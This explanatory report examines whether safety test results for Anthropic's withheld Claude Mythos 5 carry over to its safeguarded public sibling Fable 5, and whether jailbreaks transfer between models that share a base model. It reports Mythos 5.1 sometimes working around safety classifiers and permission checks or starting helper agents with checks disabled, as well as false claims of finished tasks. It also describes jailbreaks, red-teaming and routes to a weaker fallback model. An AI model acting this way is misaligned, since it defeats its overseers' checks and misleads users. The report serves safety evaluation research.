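# Whether safety evaluations transfer between a withheld AI model and its weakened public version

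## What are a withheld model and its public sibling, and what would it mean for an evaluation to transfer?

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one large language model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software, through a programme named Project Glasswing. The pair's *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic reports its tests of them, describes them as two configurations of the same model. They share their weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

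Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and given it only to partners. The company offered a public version less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two-track arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards and access rules.

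In a tiered release, a developer offers versions with different capabilities or safeguards to different groups of users. The withheld model is the version or configuration that the developer keeps internal or gives only to vetted users. Its public sibling is the generally available version, which has less usable capability and may share the withheld model's weights, its base model, or only its product line. Developers run many safety tests before a release but seldom run every test on both versions, so it matters whether a result for one can replace a test of the other.

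The withheld model and its public sibling can each have more than one configuration. In its launch post, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards in place, while Glasswing partners received it with the cyber safeguards removed. When a request triggers a safeguard in the public version, the response in the company's apps differs from the default response through the programming interface.

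### How developers make a model, and what surrounds it in use

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict very large amounts of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses. Along the way, developers save snapshots, which are copies of the model's weights at one point in training. Some evaluations use an earlier snapshot than the one developers release.

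Developers also keep a helpful-only version, which lacks refusal training, to measure what the model could do if it never refused. This version is easy to confuse with the withheld model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, in one place describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. The second description is accurate. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, so it has the same refusal training, and in Anthropic's tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

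Users always interact with a model's weights as part of a larger system. That system includes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The prompt can noticeably change results. When Anthropic tested the 5.1 model on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. The system may also include safeguard classifiers, which screen traffic and block or reroute risky requests, and a fallback, which hands flagged requests to a less capable model. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, instructions and filters, and two combinations can differ in any of these parts.

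### Four ways of making the weaker version

The mildest intervention leaves the weights unchanged and puts classifiers around them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The network keeps all the withheld model's abilities, and anyone who gets past the classifiers can use those abilities.

A developer can instead give two versions different post-training on a shared base. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the company made by further training its public model, GPT-5.4, to refuse less security work. OpenAI restricted this version to vetted defenders. It also gave the model new abilities, such as analysing compiled software without the source code, so the siblings differ in skill as well as in willingness to help.

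A deeper change is to remove the capability itself through the choice of training methods or data. ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after Mythos Preview. Such efforts can have uneven results. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic deliberately avoided training that model on cyber tasks, but that it still became much better at them because it had become more capable in general. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks.

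Finally, a developer can offer a smaller model, or let the model do less computation per answer. Opus 5 has an effort setting that lets customers trade quality against cost. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5, a lesser model in the same family, lighter safeguards than Fable 5, reasoning that it is significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. A limit on computation is weak if users can add more. OpenAI noted that people had already gotten increasingly strong cyber capabilities from existing models by building elaborate software around them and letting them compute for longer.

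Developers combine these methods, which makes any single score harder to interpret. Opus 5 has both classifiers and a gap in its training. If it fails to produce an exploit, it may lack the skill, or a classifier may have stopped it. The failure is evidence about the weights only in the first case.

### Three kinds of evaluation, and the safety case

A capability evaluation measures a model's full ability at a task. OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test, measures how well a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human guidance. The hard part is elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A low score may reflect a poor attempt or a refusal rather than a lack of ability, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for biological red-teaming, in which experts tested how far the model could help with a weapon.

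A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as deceive its users or go along with misuse. One example is Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Realism matters more than elicitation here, because the aim is to learn how the model behaves in ordinary use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

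Robustness evaluations measure how well safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them. Before the June launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would defeat Fable 5's safeguards across many requests. Over 1,000 hours of testing produced none. Within about three weeks, the company had suspended both models and brought them back. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had led to US export controls and the suspension. A robustness result therefore applies to a particular set of safeguards at a particular time, and it can become outdated even if the weights don't change.

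Some tests mix these kinds. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. This result is reassuring about the public product, but it doesn't separate the requests the model declined from those a classifier blocked. Mythos 5 has no cyber classifiers, so applying the result to it would require knowing which requests the model itself declined.

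Developers bring such results together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use. Anthropic does roughly this in its Risk Reports, which describe how capabilities, threats and protections fit together across all its models. The use matters because it affects which risks a developer has to consider. When Anthropic made the weights of Mythos 5 generally available as Fable 5, it had to consider two routes to harm that had not arisen for the partners-only Mythos Preview: a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers, or it could undermine decisions inside major governments.

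### What transfer means, and in which direction

An evaluation transfers when a conclusion it established for one version is justified for the other without further testing. This requires the original result, an account of how the two versions differ, and a reason to think the conclusion still holds despite the difference. The account might be that both versions have the same weights, or that one is weaker at everything. These accounts support different conclusions, and either could be false.

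An evaluation's conclusion can transfer even if its score does not. If a withheld model falls below a danger threshold and its sibling is weaker in the relevant respects, the sibling will score lower and so also fall below the threshold. This argument is an inherited bound, and developers use it. Anthropic began the risk assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 by observing that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

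Developers have both versions, and they mostly reason from the withheld one to the public one because the stronger version is the natural place to look for danger. In its launch post, for example, Anthropic inferred from the audit of Mythos 5 that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar", because the underlying model is the same. Outsiders can access only the public version, so they have to reason from it to the withheld one.

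Capability results support different inferences depending on which model was tested. If the withheld model can do everything its public sibling can, then the public model's success on a task shows that the withheld model can do it too, and the withheld model's inability to do a task shows that the public model can't either. The reverse inferences fail because a classifier may have caused the public model's failure, and the withheld model's success may depend on an ability that the developer removed from the public version. When the siblings are separate models, the assumption that the withheld one can do everything the public one can also needs checking. For example, Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at writing exploits, yet it surpassed Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Propensities have no such order, since being weaker does not in itself make a model more or less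 honest.

Whether results transfer can depend on the test, as an invented case shows. A company trains one model and offers it to partners on its own and to the public behind a classifier that blocks questions about opening electronic locks. In the company's tests, the partner version opens forty of fifty locks and falsely reports success on four of a hundred office tasks that are impossible to finish.

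The rate of false reports should hold for the public version, because both versions use the same weights to write reports and office work does not trigger the classifier. The result for locks does not hold, since a member of the public who asks plainly will not open any, but it does indicate what someone could achieve by defeating the classifier. The company cannot learn from the partner version how often people will defeat the classifier, because that version doesn't have one.

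Now suppose the company drops the classifier and instead trains the public version further to refuse questions about locks. The two versions no longer have the same weights. The extra training may have changed how the public version reports on its office tasks, perhaps for the better, so applying the figure of four in a hundred to it requires either a new test or evidence that this kind of training doesn't affect honesty.

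### Why developers and outsiders rely on transfer

Full evaluation is expensive, especially when it needs people. Anthropic's biological uplift trial for Mythos 5 tested how much the model added to what people could do. It used five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced language-model user. A chemical trial used ten PhD chemists, three of whom worked with only the internet. In another exercise, six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, spent 16 hours on a plant-disease problem, and independent specialists then graded their plans. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, the 5.1 pair in September and the 5.2 pair in November. Repeating every human trial for every configuration at that pace would be very hard.

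In the June system card, Anthropic explains that it chose which model to test according to context, using Mythos 5 to assess underlying capability and Fable 5 to assess what the public would experience. It sometimes states explicitly that results for one model apply to the other. For example, it gives results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5" on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and on other attacks against AI agents. Elsewhere, readers have to make the inference themselves.

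Outsiders have less choice about which versions to test. Anthropic gives selected external evaluators versions with and without refusal training, but it runs most of its evaluations itself. Mythos Preview had no public sibling at launch, and anyone without special access had to take the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on trust. That was the first system card the company had published for a model it was not making generally available.

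Outside testers can learn only so much from a public version. When independent testers tried to benchmark Fable 5, it refused some prompts, and the less capable Opus 4.8 answered others in its place, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions, because using Fable 5 meant letting Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded each switch of model in a separate log event, so a tester who overlooked these events could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

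## Which results carry over when the two versions have identical weights?

Identical weights are the best reason to apply one version's results to the other, and Anthropic has given that reason for all three of its Fable and Mythos pairs. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relies on it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* when discussing the November pair's system card, writing "Mythos" by default and mentioning Fable only where the two differ in an important way. This is reasonable as long as readers can tell where the important differences are. Those differences all come from what Anthropic adds to the public version outside the weights.

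### From a flagged request to another model's answer

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a conversation. If the probe flags an exchange as related to cybersecurity, the exchange goes to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The classifier combines its own assessment with the probe's output to determine whether to block the conversation.

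To train the classifier, Anthropic started with harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many actions in a row, because it sees such tasks as the route to widespread abuse. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards covering biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

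According to Anthropic's June system card, the handling of a flagged request depends on the product. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request passes automatically to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the app tells the user which model answered. When a developer calls Fable 5 through the API, a flagged request stops by default, and the response gives a reason for the refusal. Developers can write their own retry logic or have Anthropic's servers pass flagged requests to a fallback model they choose. In some other Claude products, the switch to Opus is automatic and users can't turn it off.

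The public version therefore combines two models. In assessing its risks, Anthropic describes Fable's overall tendencies as generally "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". A flagged request gets an answer from Opus 4.8 or, on the default API settings, a refusal, but not the withheld model's answer.

### How far apart the two averages can be

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a test gives every session a score from 0 to 1, and both versions receive the same requests. In a share q of the sessions, a safeguard fires in the public version. In all the others, the same weights receive the same input and score the same on average. Any difference between the two overall averages must then come from the flagged sessions:

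public average − withheld average = q × (public average in flagged sessions − withheld average in flagged sessions)

Both averages inside the brackets lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. The two overall averages therefore differ by at most q.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Across all ordinary use, the two versions' averages on any measure of this kind must therefore be within five percentage points of each other, however well or badly Opus 4.8 performs.

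Within one subject, q can be far higher than it is across all sessions, and when q is near 1, the bound allows almost any difference. Suppose 4% of sessions involve writing exploits, and the classifiers catch all of these and never fire elsewhere. Suppose the withheld model succeeds in 98% of exploit sessions and the fallback model in 9%. The gap is 89 points within exploit work but only 3.6 points when averaged over all sessions, so someone who looked only at the average would think the two products were similar.

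The bound is also weak for rare behaviour. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The bound of five percentage points is more than 500 times that rate, so the public version could do these things hundreds of times as often and still stay within it. Ruling that out requires knowing how often the fallback model does them.

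For results to carry over, the two versions must also have the same system prompt and settings and face the same requests. Glasswing partners defend software, so their sessions presumably contain much more security work than the public's, and an average over their traffic describes a different set of tasks. Tests also contain more sensitive material than ordinary traffic, because evaluators include it deliberately. The safeguards fired in about a fifth of the trials on one programming benchmark, in over half of the conversations in a misuse audit and in nearly every attempt at an exploit-writing test. For each of these, the relevant q is the share in that test, not the 5% figure for ordinary traffic.

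### Ordinary capability tests

Anthropic's June card gives scores on several tests for both versions and for the fallback model. Fable 5's scores come from the public system, with its safeguards and fallback active.

| Test (scores in per cent) | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder version) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
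| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at the command line) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence here that capability results carry over. Fable 5 scored only 0.3 points below Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by 11 points, so frequent fallback to it would have visibly lowered Fable 5's score. The tie on OSWorld-Verified is less informative because Opus 4.8 does nearly as well as Mythos 5 there, and even frequent fallback might have gone unnoticed.

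Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 programming tasks, which each model attempted five times. In 93 of Fable 5's 445 trials (20.9%), a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. The bound therefore allows the two versions' scores to differ by up to 20.9 points, and they actually differed by 3.7.

Fable 5's overall loss of 3.7 points is still more than one might expect. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark, so if the safeguards had picked a random fifth of the trials, Fable 5 should have lost only about 1.1 points. The actual loss implies a drop of nearly 18 points within the flagged trials. Perhaps the safeguards fire most on the tasks where the stronger model has the biggest lead, or perhaps Opus 4.8 does badly when it takes over half-finished work. Chance could also account for much of the 3.7-point loss, which has a standard error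 of about 2.3 points if the 445 trials for each version are independent.

The gap seems to have persisted in the next pair. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's table. A footnote attributed the loss to the cyber safeguards, which had been triggered by tasks that paddo describes as unrelated to cybersecurity. The September system card lists a newer version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the two gaps probably aren't quite comparable.

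Some harmless work falls entirely inside a blocked category. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program with its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests. Anthropic gave no separate result for Fable 5, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. A company that wanted to rebuild its own lost source code could not use Mythos 5's score to predict how much Fable 5 would help.

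These gaps can also change while the weights stay the same. According to paddo, many users complained after Fable 5 returned in July that it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm found in about a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. Fable 5.1 blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did.

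### Cyber results that Anthropic inferred

The two versions should differ most in cybersecurity, but Anthropic tested only one of them in that area. Its Firefox 147 evaluation gives a model 50 categories of crashes from an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine, with most of the browser's usual defences absent. The model has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials (five per category), compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 had managed 22, or 8.8%.

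There is no figure for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reasoned that because the classifiers had fired consistently on every cyber evaluation it tried, Fable 5.1 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8, and it concluded that the public version gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. If so, the same weights have a success rate of 98% for vetted users and roughly 9% for everyone else. This estimate is plausible for writing exploits when users don't deliberately try to defeat the classifiers, but Anthropic's conclusion is too broad as a claim about cyber tasks in general.

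One problem is that Fable 5.1's safeguards allow some security work. Users at every access level, including general availability, can have it search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocks searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, because attackers are more likely to need that. Permitted requests don't trigger a fallback, so the user gets the full ability of Mythos 5.1's weights. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker and 24 files of vulnerable code. The model identified the flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. The policy allows both, and the model produced no working exploits.

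On the OSS-Fuzz evaluation, Mythos 5.1 found at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the June card. The task also includes starting to develop an exploit, which is why it triggers the classifiers. Asking only for flaws in source code is within the policy. If OSS-Fuzz is a fair guide to that narrower task, Fable 5.1 is about 17 points better at it than Opus 4.8, even though the two supposedly match. The extra danger may be slight, since Opus 5 is also generally available, has the same permission and scored 79.4%. But Anthropic gave a different argument, based on Opus 4.8's results.

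Another problem is that safeguards can trigger late. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. It awards up to 16 flags for successive steps, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but according to Anthropic they did so after an average of 27 turns. Until then, the attempts ran on the same weights as Mythos 5. A fallback model that took over would start with any notes and partial exploits already produced.

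Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 flags when it worked alone, and Mythos 5 averaged 10.75. A run that begins with one model and ends with the other could score somewhere in between. A head start of 27 turns out of a possible 300 may not help much, though those turns could include an insight that the later ones depend on. Running the benchmark on Fable with fallback in place would show how much the early turns help.

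The estimate also depends on the product. "Nearly identical to Opus 4.8" applies to the apps and other products that switch models automatically. On the API's default settings, a flagged request gets no answer, so Fable 5.1 should do worse there than Opus 4.8 alone.

### Behaviour with the safeguards on

Anthropic's main behavioural audits test the bare weights. An investigator model tries to draw out bad behaviour by simulating users and sometimes tools, and a judge model then scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. Anthropic based its inference about Fable 5's alignment on the June audit, which ran about 2,900 investigations of Mythos 5.

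The shared weights don't fully justify that inference, because Opus 4.8 often answers in flagged conversations. The inference was still reasonable in June, because Opus 4.8 had scored about the same as Mythos 5, and how often one model replaces another matters little if they behave alike. But two models with similar average scores could still differ on the requests that trigger the classifiers, and only a test of the whole system would show this.

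In a small test, Anthropic placed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and an older model, Sonnet 4.6, behind the misuse classifiers that each had in production, and left Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 working. The investigator used only the scenarios designed to draw out misuse and could take at most 50 actions in each of roughly 440 investigations per model. More than half of the conversations with Fable fell back, so the simple bound was useless. Overall, Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8.

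This result is surprising because Opus 4.8 answered in so many of the conversations. Fable's own weights may have handled the unflagged requests better than Opus 4.8 would have. The switch may also have disrupted the investigator's attempts, or Fable's stricter classifiers may have caught something that Opus 4.8's let through. The overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The test also didn't include Mythos 5, so it compares three public products and doesn't show how far Fable 5 differs from the withheld model.

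The September audit compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 directly on about 720 scenarios, all of them conversations in which the investigator made up any tool results. Fable 5.1 ran with every classifier, and fell back to Opus 4.8 for cyber requests and to Opus 5 for biology and AI research. Mythos 5.1 ran with every classifier except the cyber ones. Its classifiers could stop a conversation but not pass it to another model. Anthropic found that fallback caused minor regressions on several measures because the fallback model was sometimes less aligned. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on the measure of helping with forbidden cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributed to its missing cyber classifiers.

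The regressions probably come from Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5, but the public version kept passing cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which no longer matched the withheld model it was standing in for. A newer withheld model can therefore make an old approximation worse even if the fallback doesn't change. Opus 5 is the better-behaved substitute. Anthropic reported that it scored better than both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the behavioural audit, and that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 in September.

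How serious this is depends on what the scores measure. Anthropic argues that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help, and that the fallback model is also less able to help with anything dangerous. This is a good argument about misuse, but it is less convincing for a model that acts badly on its own initiative, because a less capable model can still delete the wrong files. paddo also noticed in the September card that every successful break in Anthropic's attack evaluations of Fable 5.1 had run on the fallback model. An attacker who can trigger the classifiers may therefore reach a model that is easier to break.

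Many other behavioural results should carry over almost unchanged, as the rate of false reports did in the invented case of the locks. The September audit found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to flatter users or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Both findings should carry over because these faults show up in office work and ordinary programming, where the classifiers rarely fire.

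### The effect of the system prompt

The two models also gave nearly the same results on plainly harmful requests. The test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures how often a response does not help with the requested harm. In Anthropic's June card, the rate on the API was 96.94% for Fable 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5. The 0.15-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, about 0.2 points. Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% on the same test, so fallback to that model could hardly have changed the result much.

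A few paragraphs of system prompt affect the results far more than the choice of sibling does. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of requests on the API without a system prompt, and to 99.53% on claude.ai with the near-final production prompt. That gap of nearly five points is more than thirty times the gap between the siblings in June, and the rate of harmful responses on claude.ai was about an eleventh of the rate on the API. Anthropic ran both tests without its production safeguards, so classifiers and fallback can't explain the difference.

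Many of the problematic answers were to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but gave specific advice on injecting more safely. Anthropic's graders deliberately mark such answers strictly, and many of the answers discouraged drug use. The claude.ai system prompt largely prevents the problem. Its effect may be just as large in long conversations about child safety. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% (±6 points) of these conversations on the API and 100% on claude.ai.

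These results differ mainly between the app and the API. A member of the public who builds a product on Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gets much the same behaviour as a vetted partner using Mythos 5.1 in the same way, except where a safeguard intervenes. Someone using the app gets much more cautious behaviour. An outsider who tested Fable 5.1 in the app and applied the result to Mythos 5.1 would underestimate its harmful responses by a factor of eleven. The names can also mislead, because where this part of the September card distinguishes the two versions, "Mythos 5.1" means the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai with one.

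A single product's score can change between reports even when its weights do not. Fable 5's rate on claude.ai rose from 98.51% in the June card to 99.54% in the September card, while its API rate was 96.94% in both. Anthropic attributes differences between cards to routine updates of its evaluations. Another possible cause is that the June run had the classifiers and fallback active, while the September section left them out.

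### The safeguard that users could not see

The public version, as described so far, is a mixture of two tested models. For its first few days, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about topics such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, because it was concerned that the model would speed up other companies' work on frontier AI. In the original system card, Anthropic stated that these limits, unlike the other interventions, "will not be visible to the user", so Fable 5 would still answer under its own name, but less usefully.

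Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic then reversed the decision. Its developer account announced that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did, and that users would see this every time. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's changelog on 11 June, two days after the launch.

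With q at 0.0003, the hidden safeguard could shift an average over ordinary traffic by at most 0.03 percentage points, less than any other safeguard could. It still weakened the claim that the two versions were equivalent, because that claim depends on knowing where they differ. Testers who see a fallback notice can count the affected sessions, exclude them and treat the rest as evidence about Mythos 5, but nobody outside the company could tell which sessions the hidden safeguard had affected.

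The hidden safeguard also added a third kind of behaviour to the mixture. Neither model's evaluations described it, because the tests of Mythos 5 covered the weights without the intervention and the tests of Opus 4.8 covered a different model. Anthropic evidently thought this needed a comment, since the original card had a footnote about the alignment of models with the first safeguard. The company deleted the footnote as irrelevant once it had replaced that safeguard.

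Hiding the safeguard was a worse problem because it applied to requests about AI development. Anthropic already had to consider that a misaligned public version might undermine research at other AI developers. Those developers' requests were the most likely to trigger the hidden safeguard, and to a customer, a deliberately weakened model can look much like one that is sabotaging the work. Since the change, a flagged request about AI development is either sent to Opus 4.8 or refused with a reason, and the developer can see from the notice why the answer was weaker.

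## Does sharing a base model make two versions fail in the same ways?

Two copies of a base model no longer have identical weights once a developer gives them different post-training, so a safety result for one may not hold for the other. OpenAI's cyber models for vetted users differ from its public models in this way. Whether a result transfers depends on how much of the tested behaviour comes from pretraining and how much post-training changed it.

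### The same jailbreaks on 150 models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, break on the same jailbreaks. It starts from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with 1 billion parameters each. The collection covers 25 data recipes (ways of choosing, filtering and mixing the pretraining text), with three pretraining runs for each. The three runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training text.

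The researchers post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, producing 150 models. They used Tülu 3, a published recipe that includes examples of refusing harmful requests, and changed only the order of the training examples between the two copies. Each model then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, for a total of about 9.6 million responses. A separate model labelled each response as a refusal or not. This gave every model a profile, which lists how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

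To compare two models, the researchers correlated their profiles. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. A standard correction removes this noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

A model's reliability is the consistency of its profile across its own responses. To estimate it, the researchers correlated the rates from odd-numbered responses with the rates from even-numbered ones, then adjusted the result upwards because each half contains only ten responses per prompt. If the halves correlate at h, the adjusted reliability is 2h/(1 + h). For example, if h is 0.9 for both models, each reliability is about 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.74 after correction.

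| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | A prompt that nearly always breaks one also nearly always breaks the other | A 10–20 point lead of one attack over another reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Sharing a pretraining run raises the correlation by 0.173 over sharing only the data, while sharing only the data raises it by 0.032 over sharing neither. The three cases ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. Models from the same run match so closely that the researchers could use one model's profile to pick out its sibling from among the 75 runs every time.

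"Nearly always" in the table means at least nine times in ten, and chance explains part of the shortfall from 100%. A prompt with a true success rate of exactly 90% would reach 18 successes in 20 only about 68% of the time, so some borderline prompts miss the cutoff even when the model hasn't changed.

Failures still correlate at 0.779 between models that share neither data nor a training run, because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and give way to the strongest jailbreaks. Some prompts combine one of 300 requests with one of 91 attack templates, so Chang and colleagues could subtract each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty. After they did, the extra correlation from sharing a run grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on those prompts. The same template was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a run, but in only 27% of pairs trained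 on the same data in different runs.

Using the same training recipe is a poor substitute for using the same pretrained weights. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and order of text. Models from these three runs correlated at only 0.844 across runs, much nearer to 0.811 than to 0.984. Tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic had apparently made the runs diverge. Even a late split may matter. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one run that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training.

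OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. The new rounds are essential if a model comes from a new pretraining run, because its worst weaknesses may not be among the old jailbreaks. The old jailbreaks are still worth trying. The researchers found that the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data.

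### Which prompts work, and how often

A correlation between two models' jailbreak success rates measures whether the rates rise and fall together across attacks, but not how high they are. Suppose three jailbreaks succeed against one model 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and against its sibling 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The rates correlate perfectly, yet each jailbreak succeeds 20 percentage points more often against the sibling. A red team could test either model to learn which of these attacks work best, but would have to test both to learn how often they succeed against each.

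How often a model fails has different causes from which prompts it fails on. Across the 150 models, the data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in failure rate, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%), but the choice of data clearly matters a good deal for how often a model fails and very little for which prompts it fails on. Reshuffling the post-training examples also changes the failure rate but barely changes which prompts cause failures.

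For a tiered release, this suggests reusing the list of successful attacks but measuring their success rates again. That advice depends on the result holding for commercial models, and there are several reasons it might not.

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The gap also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters and did not shrink steadily with size. Repeating the experiment at frontier scale would take a lot of computing time, since each run in an earlier set of ten 7-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The result may also be specific to refusals. In experiments with BERT, an older language model, a new fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on ordinary tasks than a new pretraining seed did.

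Another weakness is that the automatic judge often missed refusals. Its average failure rate was 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The gap between siblings and models that shared only data was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same responses, so the judge's errors don't account for the whole gap.

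The most important limit in applying this result to tiered releases is that the siblings had almost the same post-training. Real siblings differ in what the developer trained them to do, so 0.984 is probably near the top of the range for them. However, in one experiment with the three base models of one recipe, the researchers replaced Tülu 3's safety examples with the same number from other public sets and left the rest of the post-training unchanged. The advantage of sharing a run was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the old ones.

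This shows that the effect isn't specific to Tülu 3's safety data. But each figure compares models trained on the same safety examples. Developers of tiered releases need to compare two copies of one base model after each copy has been trained on different safety examples, which neither figure does.

Models that share only a product line have even fewer failures in common. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to build a collection of attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each collection on the other three. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks in a collection drew a harmful answer from the model they were designed for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did so from another generation. On Gemma 3, harmful requests with no attack around them succeeded 11.3% of the time, while attacks designed for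 other generations succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. The mix of requests differs, so this comparison is loose, but the attacks from other generations evidently gave little advantage.

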